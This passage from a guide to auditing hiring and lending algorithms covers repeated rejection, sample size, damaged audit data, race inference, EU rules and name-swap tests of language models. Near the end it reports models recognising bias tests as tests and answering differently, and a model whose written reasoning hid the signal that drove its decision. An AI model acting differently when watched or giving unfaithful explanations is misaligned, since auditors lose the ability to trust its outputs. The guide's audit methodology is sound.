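Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline for each applicant from the positions that person had applied to, then averaged the results. As a rough estimate, if four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, about 3 percent of applicants would be rejected all four times. The observed figure was 10 percent. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

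#### The comparison with a field experiment

The researchers then looked for a similar excess in hiring that did not depend on one vendor. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) had sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

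The experiment generally did not send the same résumé to several jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and several other details. Repeated rejection was close to the baseline. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2 percent heard from neither employer, against a predicted 57.7 percent. Among those with four, 28.9 percent heard from no employer, against a predicted 33.3 percent. A statistical test found no significant departure from independence. The researchers conclude that the excess repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

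The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere even if the employers have nothing in common. Suppose every employer independently rejects half of the applicants 20 percent of the time and the other half 64 percent of the time. The average rejection rate is 42 percent, almost the same as at pymetrics, but about 8 percent of applicants would be rejected four times out of four. That is close to the 10 percent that the study observed, even though these hypothetical employers share no algorithm.

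Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection, but not the one on adverse impact. Their earlier work with Toups also gives a reason for caution. It compared AI models with dermatologists on the same cases and found that both produced more uniform results than independence would predict, the dermatologists more so than the models. The shared models and reused scores are good evidence that pymetrics causes some repeated rejection, but how much of the excess it causes is still unknown.

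#### Whether rejected applicants had other chances

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm would shut people out. If employers hire one after another from the same ranking, each takes the highest-ranked candidate left, so an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by a later one. This argument fits employers that work down a list until they have filled their places, but it fits pymetrics less well, because an applicant who scores below a fixed cut-off stays below it no matter how many stronger candidates have found jobs elsewhere.

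To find out whether rejected applicants would have done better by applying more widely, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 people through 495 of its models. This test goes beyond Level 2 because it requires new queries to the system. The company produced results for 939 people, and each of them was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

Few people could apply to 495 jobs, however, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had faced, and drew positions at random from this set. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Most people in the pymetrics records applied only once.

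### What the records leave out

Decision records can show where a disparity occurs without showing what causes it. pymetrics' models did not use names, race or sex, so the disparities must have come from how people played the games. Bana told Smith she guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons, and she pointed out that someone living in poverty may have good reason to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees whose play trained the models were not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but she stressed that the study contains no causal evidence. An auditor would have to examine the games and the training data to test these explanations.

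The records also do not show whether a high score predicts good work. If cautious players make better financial analysts, the employer has a possible defence of the finance model; otherwise, the model excludes people for no benefit. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell which was true for any position. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a different model that served the employer as well with a smaller disparity.

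People who never applied do not appear in the records. Suppose 400 members of group B are interested in a job, but 200 of them give up when they learn that they must play timed games on a computer. If the tool recommends half of those who remain and half of group A, the impact ratio is 1.00. According to the federal guidelines in *Information on impact* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. People who start an application can also be missing from the data. Bommasani and colleagues removed applications without a score, which would exclude anyone who opened the games and did not finish them. An auditor who suspects that one group leaves the games unfinished more often should ask for the unscored rows as well.

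## Sample size, missing data and unknown group membership

An impact ratio of 0.75 can be strong evidence of a disparity or almost none, depending on how many people the auditor counted. The records may also have gaps that shift the ratio, and many auditees never asked applicants about their race.

### The same ratio in small and large samples

Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. With about 50 people of each sex, a z-test gives a z of 1.5, so chance could explain the gap. With 500 of each, z is 4.7, and chance is an implausible explanation. In a very large sample, even a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant.

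| People per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 1.5 | −4 to 34 points | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 500 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 4.7 | 9 to 21 points | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The last two columns are confidence intervals, which show the range of underlying values that fit the data reasonably well. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For the gap between selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the interval is:

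(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂]

To find the range for the ratio, the auditor divides and multiplies the observed ratio by exp(1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)]). With 500 people per group, this factor is 1.13 and the range is 0.66 to 0.85. The auditor can then be nearly certain that the tool selects women less often, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

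These intervals show the uncertainty about how the tool treats applicants in general. If the records cover everyone who applied in a given year, the auditor knows that year's gap exactly, however few people applied.

### Why "no significant disparity" does not mean parity

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. If a tool's underlying selection rates are 60 and 45 percent, a test with 50 people per group has a power of about 32 percent, so roughly two audits in three would find no significant disparity. With 500 per group, the power is above 99 percent. A vendor that wants an audit to find no significant disparity therefore has a reason to provide as little data as possible.

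Equal rates in a small sample don't establish parity either. If 25 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women pass, the impact ratio is 1.00, but its confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.48. An auditor who wants to claim parity should state in advance the largest disparity they would accept, then check that the whole interval is within that limit. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group and a ratio of 1.00, the interval ran from 0.92 to 1.08, so the auditor could rule out a ratio below 0.80.

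### Planning the sample

Before asking for data, the auditor can work out how many people the test needs. The auditor picks the smallest gap worth detecting, guesses the selection rates, and calculates the number required in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80 percent. Using 1.28 instead of 0.84 raises the power to 90 percent and the sample size by about a third. At 80 percent power, detecting a difference between selection rates of 60 and 45 percent, an impact ratio of 0.75, requires about 170 people per group. Detecting an impact ratio of 0.80 requires more people, and the number rises steeply as selection rates fall.

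| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | 0.80 | 270 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 860 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.80 | 17,300 |

An employer that interviews one applicant in fifty will rarely have enough data to test a single job for bias. The auditor can extend the audit period, pool similar jobs at the risk of hiding differences between them, or report the result with its wide confidence interval.

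These numbers also hold only if the auditor knows everyone's group. If only 40 percent of applicants have a race on record, as in the pymetrics study, the auditor needs two and a half times as many applicants, or about 670 per group instead of 270.

When groups differ in size, the size of the smaller one largely determines how precisely they can be compared. New York City's 2 percent limit would therefore make more sense as a head count. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that auditors justify leaving out categories below the limit by saying that they are too small for meaningful statistical analysis. But the rule lets an auditor drop a category with 1.9 percent of 10,000 applicants, which has 190 members. If the tool selects 48 percent of them and 60 percent of everyone else, a test will detect the gap about nine times in ten. The rule requires a ratio for a category with 10 percent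 of 300 applicants, which has only 30 members, and the same test would detect the same gap about one time in four.

### Audits with damaged data

The formulas assume complete and accurate records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested what happens when records are incomplete or inaccurate by simulating audits on two public datasets. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The simulated model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the audits compared Black with white people. The second covers 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. The model predicted who had public health insurance, and the audits compared Black and Native American people with white people.

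The researchers trained a model on 70 percent of the data and audited it on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. They resampled the audit data 500 times to get a 95 percent range for each fairness metric. They then damaged the audit data and checked whether the new estimates fell within that range and whether an auditor would still reach the right conclusion. Because the models had fairly small racial gaps, they also made versions with large gaps by reassigning 95 percent of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

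The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access:

- **Totals only.** The auditor receives the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it investigated the Dutch tax administration's childcare benefit fraud algorithm in 2021, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
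- **Records with predictions.** The auditor has individual records with outcomes, and either the model's predictions or a way to obtain them by querying the model. ProPublica's COMPAS data fit this description.
- **Records without predictions.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings but can't run it, so they train a copy on part of the data. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did something similar with a family benefits agency's fraud model in 2023, using its own simulated cases.

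#### Small samples

The typical estimate stayed accurate as the sample shrank, but the spread of estimates grew quickly below 1,000 people. In the parole data, the true gap was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, but more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 percent of samples of 500 showed a disadvantage for white people instead.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for an audit of one fixed model, because the simulations added variation by retraining the model for every split and resampling samples that were already small. By the usual formula, sampling error alone would reverse the sign of the gap in only about 1 percent of samples of 1,000. An audit can still get the direction of a small gap wrong when the groups are small, and Zaccour and colleagues advise having at least several hundred people in each group even when the data are otherwise perfect.

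Training a copy of the model worked as well as having the real predictions, provided the final test sample was equally large. But training the copy took 70 percent of the auditor's data. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 160 percent more data to make up for that loss.

#### Missing features

A feature is one of the inputs a model uses, such as age or number of previous arrests. If the records already contain the model's predictions, the auditor can compare groups without the features. If the auditor has to run the records through the model to get predictions, missing features can distort the estimated gap between groups. Removing one important feature was enough to mislead the auditor, and where the true gap was large, the estimate moved towards zero. Removing only weak features also pushed the estimates outside the baseline range, after five to seven features in the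 parole data and two or three in the insurance data.

The experiment may exaggerate how much missing features hide a large gap, because the researchers created the large gaps by assigning people to groups according to the original predictions. Anything that changes those predictions will shrink the gap almost automatically. Still, an auditor can easily see that a sample is small but can't tell that an input is missing without the full list of inputs.

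#### Uneven gaps in the records

Disadvantaged groups often have more missing values in their records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated this by deleting between 1 and 60 percent of the values in the model's five most important features, for the disadvantaged group only. The deletions made a disparity appear when the model treated the groups about equally, and somewhat reduced the disparity when the true one was large.

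When 1 percent of values were missing, an average of 72 percent of estimates stayed within the baseline range if the auditor had access to the model, and 25 percent if the auditor had to train a copy. Many of the estimates outside the range would still have led to the right conclusion. An auditor can easily check for this problem by counting the blanks in each column separately for each group.

#### Synthetic data

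Synthetic data are records that a program generates to resemble the real ones, so that the auditee doesn't have to share anyone's personal details. Replacing real data with synthetic data was the most damaging substitution in the study. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, produced data that indicated parity whether the true gap was small or large. The other three preserved part of the gap but understated it in every case where one existed. Where the gap was large, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates reported for the synthetic data fell within the baseline range.

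A synthetic data generator learns the main patterns in a dataset and smooths out the rest, which can include the pattern the auditor is looking for. An auditee could offer synthetic data in good faith, and the audit could still find no bias in a biased system.

#### Totals with privacy noise

Totals held up much better. Counts can still reveal something about an individual if a group is small, so an organisation may add random noise to each count before releasing it. Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for this, a parameter called ε sets the strength of the protection, and a lower ε means more noise. The method that Zaccour and colleagues used shifts each count up or down by an average of 1/ε people, which is about 2 people when ε is 0.5 and about 20 when ε is 0.05.

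The noise does not grow with the sample, so it matters less in larger samples. The estimates were reliable at an ε of about 0.5 or more with 1,000 people, and even at 0.05 with more than 5,000. But noise of 20 people would make a count for a group of 40 unreliable, so an auditor who wants results for combinations of race and sex needs either weaker privacy protection or more data.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend noisy totals for public release, but not as a replacement for individual records, because totals let an auditor calculate only what somebody has already decided to count. They tested each kind of damage separately, using models with a yes-or-no output and only two groups. Real audit data may have several kinds of damage at once.

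### When nobody recorded the group

Those simulated auditors all knew each person's race, but many real auditors don't. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026) says the best case is real applicant data with self-declared demographic information, but that vendors more often bring little or no such data. Brown runs BABL AI, a company that sells bias audits.

Some vendors get information about applicants' group membership from their employer clients, and others ask applicants for permission to use their data in bias tests. According to Brown, the remaining options are to use test data or to infer people's characteristics, though New York City's audit rule forbids inference.

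An auditor can also survey applicants after the decision, but selected applicants may be more willing to answer. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 380 of 1,000 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. If 80 percent of the selected applicants and 40 percent of the rejected ones in each group reply, the respondents include 400 selected and 200 rejected members of group A, and 304 selected and 248 rejected members of group B. The selection rates among respondents are 67 and 55 percent, a ratio of 0.83. The tool would fail the four-fifths rule on the full data but pass it on the survey data, even though the groups did not differ in how often selected or rejected applicants replied.

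The auditor can correct this by giving each rejected respondent twice the weight of a selected one, since rejected applicants were half as likely to reply. The correction fails if rejected members of one group are especially reluctant to answer. Asking everyone when they apply, and keeping the answers from recruiters, prevents the hiring decision from affecting who replies, but some people may still decline to answer.

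### Inferring race from surname and address

US credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but they may ask applicants their race only on a voluntary basis for compliance checks (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Regulators have therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

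Suppose census figures show that 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40 percent to group B. About 1 in every 10,000 members of group A and 4 in every 10,000 members of group B live in the applicant's neighbourhood. For each group, the auditor multiplies the surname share by the neighbourhood figure, which gives 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for group A and 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for group B. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.2, gives a 27 percent probability that the applicant belongs to group A and a 73 percent probability for group B. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same racial group.

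The auditor can then assign a group to anyone whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 50 percent, this applicant counts as a member of group B, and at 80 percent the auditor leaves them out. Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead, so the applicant counts as 0.73 of a person in group B and 0.27 in group A.

#### How the estimates go wrong

Chen and colleagues illustrate the threshold method with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the lender approves everybody. The poor one has 30 members of group A and 70 of group B, and the lender rejects everybody. The true approval rates are 70 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. But an auditor who uses only the neighbourhood and a 50 percent threshold labels everyone in the rich area as group A and everyone in the poor area as group B,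 and so reports rates of 100 and 0 percent.

The table adds a second example from Chen and colleagues, in which the lender favours group B by 10 points within each neighbourhood, and a third that reverses this preference.

| Treatment of neighbours | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender favours group B by 10 points | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
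| Lender favours group A by 10 points | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Weighting gives the exact gap when the lender treats neighbours alike. It understates the gap when the lender favours the advantaged group among neighbours, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor would most want to catch.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, which include self-reported race. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone. The threshold method overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because a high threshold leaves out Black and Hispanic applicants living outside areas where their own group predominates, and those applicants had higher approval rates than the ones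 it counts. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Critics of the case cited evidence that the method exaggerates disparities.

#### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that proxies such as surname and address generally cannot determine a disparity, however large the sample. They recommend calculating every value of the disparity that fits the data.

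For the second lender in the table, an auditor without racial data sees that 73 of 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood got loans. Of those 100 applicants, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, so between 43 and 70 of the loans went to group A. In the poor neighbourhood, 27 applicants got loans, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to group A. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 43 and 97 percent. Since 100 people got loans in total, group B's rate is 57 percent if group A's is 43, and 3 percent if group A's is 97. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A.

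Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range they calculated for the gap between one racial group and the rest included both the true gap and zero. Better proxies can narrow the range enough to be useful. In data on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, genetic variants correlated strongly enough with both race and the right dose to show that a dosing model was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose.

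Both papers assume the estimated probabilities of race are correct. Applicants may differ from their neighbours, for example if a job attracts mainly graduates, in which case even the range can be wrong. An auditor can reasonably use inferred race to decide where to investigate, but a single ratio calculated from it is weak evidence for either a pass or a failure.

### Data protection and bias testing in the EU

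In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so auditors can test for bias by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that indirect discrimination is hard to detect without knowing people's characteristics, and that the GDPR had no specific exemption for using special-category data to detect bias.

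The AI Act of 2024 created one, but only for providers (developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exemption to a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of high-risk systems may now process special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction", if they meet six conditions on top of the GDPR:

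- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
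- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article now also covers, under the same conditions, deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use the exemption where a bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, but the article does not require them to look for such bias.

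The synthetic data results in *Access Denied* should help a company meet the first condition, since they are direct evidence that synthetic records hide disparities. The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with an outside audit. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), written about the same condition in the original act, concludes that a recruitment software company could not share such data with outside researchers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is less strict. Its compliance questions include whether third parties with access have signed confidentiality agreements, which assumes that some may have access.

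Under one cautious arrangement, the auditor writes the analysis code, the company runs it, and the auditor receives only group totals, with noise added to protect privacy if the groups are small. The auditor then depends on the company to run the code on the right data. The duty to delete ethnicity data also means that a later auditor may be unable to recheck last year's figures.

The regulation's preamble justifies the wider exemption on the grounds that deployers can cause bias too, and that biased tools outside the high-risk category can keep people from public services. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that the use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text kept the strict necessity test, but the digital rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes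 weaken or complicate the safeguards for this data.

The widened exemption has applied since July 2026, but the same regulation postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Until then, many companies are allowed to test their systems for ethnic bias but have no duty under the AI Act to do so.

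## Testing the system with altered inputs (level 3)

A Level 3 auditor can submit cases to the system and see the results, which allows them to run an experiment instead of analysing past decisions. In an altered-input test, the auditor submits copies of a case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a first name, a pronoun or membership of a women's club, and compares the results. The method adapts the paired-applicant field experiment to software.

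### Building the cases

The auditor first needs realistic cases. Gaebler and colleagues used the résumés and interview transcripts of real applicants for teaching posts in Texas. Real files contain the mix of strengths and gaps that a system will process in use, but they also contain details that can contradict a substituted name. The researchers therefore replaced mentions of spouses, parenthood and ethnic background with neutral placeholders. They also randomly assigned each applicant one of three similar Texas universities.

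To signal race and gender, the team next used North Carolina's voter file to choose 20 pairs of first and last names that strongly indicated each combination of the two, and changed pronouns and titles to match. They then asked the language models under test to state each altered applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Without this check, an auditor who finds no difference can't tell whether the system ignores group membership or failed to detect it.

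Names also suggest social class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, and asks auditors for "claim discipline". If the Black names in a test are common in poorer families and the White names in richer ones, a gap in results between them might reflect class. An auditor can choose names with similar class associations, use many names for each group, and check that no single name drives the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran this last check on five language models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, but concede that they cannot separate class from race with their 40 names. The auditor can still claim that the system treats applicants with these names differently. That finding is serious whatever the names suggest, because a name has no bearing on job performance.

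Everything in the file except the altered detail has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and reran part of the test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared results on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

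### Comparing the results

When the system gives a score, the usual estimate is the average paired difference over n pairs:

average difference = (1/n) × Σ (score of altered version − score of original version)

Suppose an auditor submits six résumés to a hiring screen, each under the names John and Joan.

| Résumé | John | Joan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| 2 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
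| 3 | 81 | 77 | −4 |
| 4 | 58 | 59 | +1 |
| 5 | 90 | 87 | −3 |
| 6 | 49 | 45 | −4 |
| Average | 69.2 | 67.2 | −2.0 |

Joan scores 2 points lower than John on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.2 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so six pairs are not quite enough to rule out chance. With 60 pairs and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 1.5 points lower. The test can detect such a small gap because it compares each résumé with itself under the other name. The scores range from 45 to 90, and if the Johns' and Joans' résumés had come from different people, that variation would have hidden a 2-point difference.

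For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers carry information. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real US job postings. The model advanced only the applicant with a White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If b and c are the two counts:

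χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 509² / 1,396, or 186, which exceeds the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. If half of all applicants had passed, an auditor comparing two unrelated groups would have needed nearly nine times as many applications to estimate the gap with the same precision.

Pairs built from the same application or job posting tend to give similar results, so they don't count as separate evidence. Gaebler and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the results by application, and Gao and colleagues by job posting. An auditor who runs many comparisons also has to correct for their number. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for a racial gap and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to 0.0036, and two models' gaps were no longer significant.

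A language model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. Auditors usually set its "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. Auditors can measure the remaining variation by submitting some identical copies and counting how often the results differ. This noise should change decisions in both directions about equally often, so it makes the estimated gap less precise without pushing it towards either group.

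### What the test adds to decision records

In decision records, a gap between groups may come from the system or from differences between the applicants. In an altered-input test, the applicants are identical apart from the signal, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the system's response to the signal. The test doesn't require knowing who is qualified or collecting real applicants' race, and it can be run before the system has made any decisions about real applicants.

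Changing the name on an application tests how the name affects the score, not how being Black affects a person's chances. Critics correctly object that an auditor cannot change race in isolation. Race may affect where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they get, so two real applicants of different races rarely have the same file. Changing the name leaves the rest of the file the same.

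Gaebler and colleagues consider the test a conservative measure of disparate impact, since a system that ignores names would pass it but could still penalise people for other details associated with race. An auditor can detect more of these penalties by also altering signals such as colleges, clubs and neighbourhoods, but the audit covers only the signals that somebody thought to vary.

A résumé can still reveal a candidate's ethnic background after an employer removes the name. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 anonymised résumés that all declared the same language skills and differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. Nine language models identified the intended ethnic background about 76 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 100 percent when the clues were explicit and between 9 and 69 percent, depending on the model, when the clues were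 faint. But a model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it when scoring them. When the models scored the same résumés for a job, any shared effect of ethnic background was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

The test also doesn't show how many real applicants the bias affects. In the small example, with a cut-off of 71, the decision would change for only the first of the six résumés. A 2-point penalty could keep many women from getting an interview or almost none, depending on how many real applicants score just above the cut-off. To estimate the number, the auditor needs real applicants' scores. The test doesn't cover what recruiters do with the shortlist either.

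### Which groups language models favour

Gaebler and colleagues (2024) also tested seven other language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. These generally favoured the same racial groups as GPT-3.5, although Mistral's models showed smaller gaps. The models also rated the female versions of an application above the male ones. Gaebler and colleagues plotted the differences on a scale that ends at about 0.2 standard deviations. An advantage of that size would lift an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

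The pattern was fairly stable. For GPT-3.5, it persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. To check whether the model was responding to the Texas district's diverse student body, they substituted a mostly White district in West Virginia and found similar gaps. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that the cause may be the later stage of training in which developers try to correct bias, but they had no direct evidence for this.

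Other experiments have conflicting results about who benefits. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 study with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *What's in a Name?* found that names associated with Black women got the worst results across 42 prompt templates. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and colleagues altered the race on real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants.

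Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of bias has changed over time. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in their study, favoured White-sounding names. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Among the 13 models they tested, every significant gender gap favoured women except GPT-3.5's.

The later results cover eight companies' models and are convincing for this task. The claim of a reversal is weaker because it depends on one old model, and Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite racial gap in a model of the same name. The two teams used different applications, asked different questions and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can say which difference explains the conflict. An employer therefore can't rely on a published study of a model with the same name as the one it uses.

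### Adding realistic context

The employer's instructions can matter a great deal. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran a simple test in which models screened résumés with a prompt instructing them not to discriminate. The gaps between Black and White applicants were close to zero. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might.

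When the prompt included Meta's details and kept the anti-discrimination instructions, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, a smaller open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, and every bias that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

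The researchers suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's text were responsible, but the bias remained after those phrases were removed. Asking the leading models to reason step by step before answering made the racial gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An auditor could hardly have predicted this pattern, which is a good reason to test the complete prompt rather than a simplified one.

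The auditor also could not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They also tested a proxy for race. They added one line to anonymised résumés, naming an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

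These tests were still simpler than real hiring, since most had no detailed job description, but they cast doubt on audits that use bare prompts. In one such audit, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models current in 2026. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted disparity of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This check shows roughly what size of bias the test would have caught. However, the result applies only to short, generic prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under those conditions.

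### When the form of the test changes the answer

Another weakness of artificial cases is that a model may recognise them as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names signalling four different races, and the models always ranked them as tied. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models treat race in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time.

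To disguise the comparison, the researchers gave the models sets of four applications of varying quality. They arranged the sets so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then described only 2 percent of the requests as bias tests. An auditor can estimate the effect of race across many such sets, even though no single set contains two identical applications.

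A candidate's position in the list also affects their ranking. In the same study, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first would mistake the effect of position for racial bias. Submitting every pair in both orders prevents this mistake.

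Whether the model may declare a tie can matter even more. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and one comparison with Anglo applicants produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. That label fits if the employer's system allows ties, but a system that must produce a strict ranking will break ties somehow, and that affects real applicants. The test should use the same format as the employer's system.

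#### The audit of decision models

The largest study of these effects, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), tested decision models, a new type of AI model that returns a choice with a probability instead of writing text. Companies have begun using these models for tasks such as scoring job candidates, and software may act on the answer without a person checking it. The study collected 1,638,000 decisions from twelve models, including some ordinary language models for comparison. It used public collections of test questions about stereotypes, not job applications.

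One question describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, and the model has to choose whether drug users there are "poor", "rich" or "can't answer". The last option is correct because the description contains no evidence either way. The researchers asked every question of this kind twice, with the first two options swapped.

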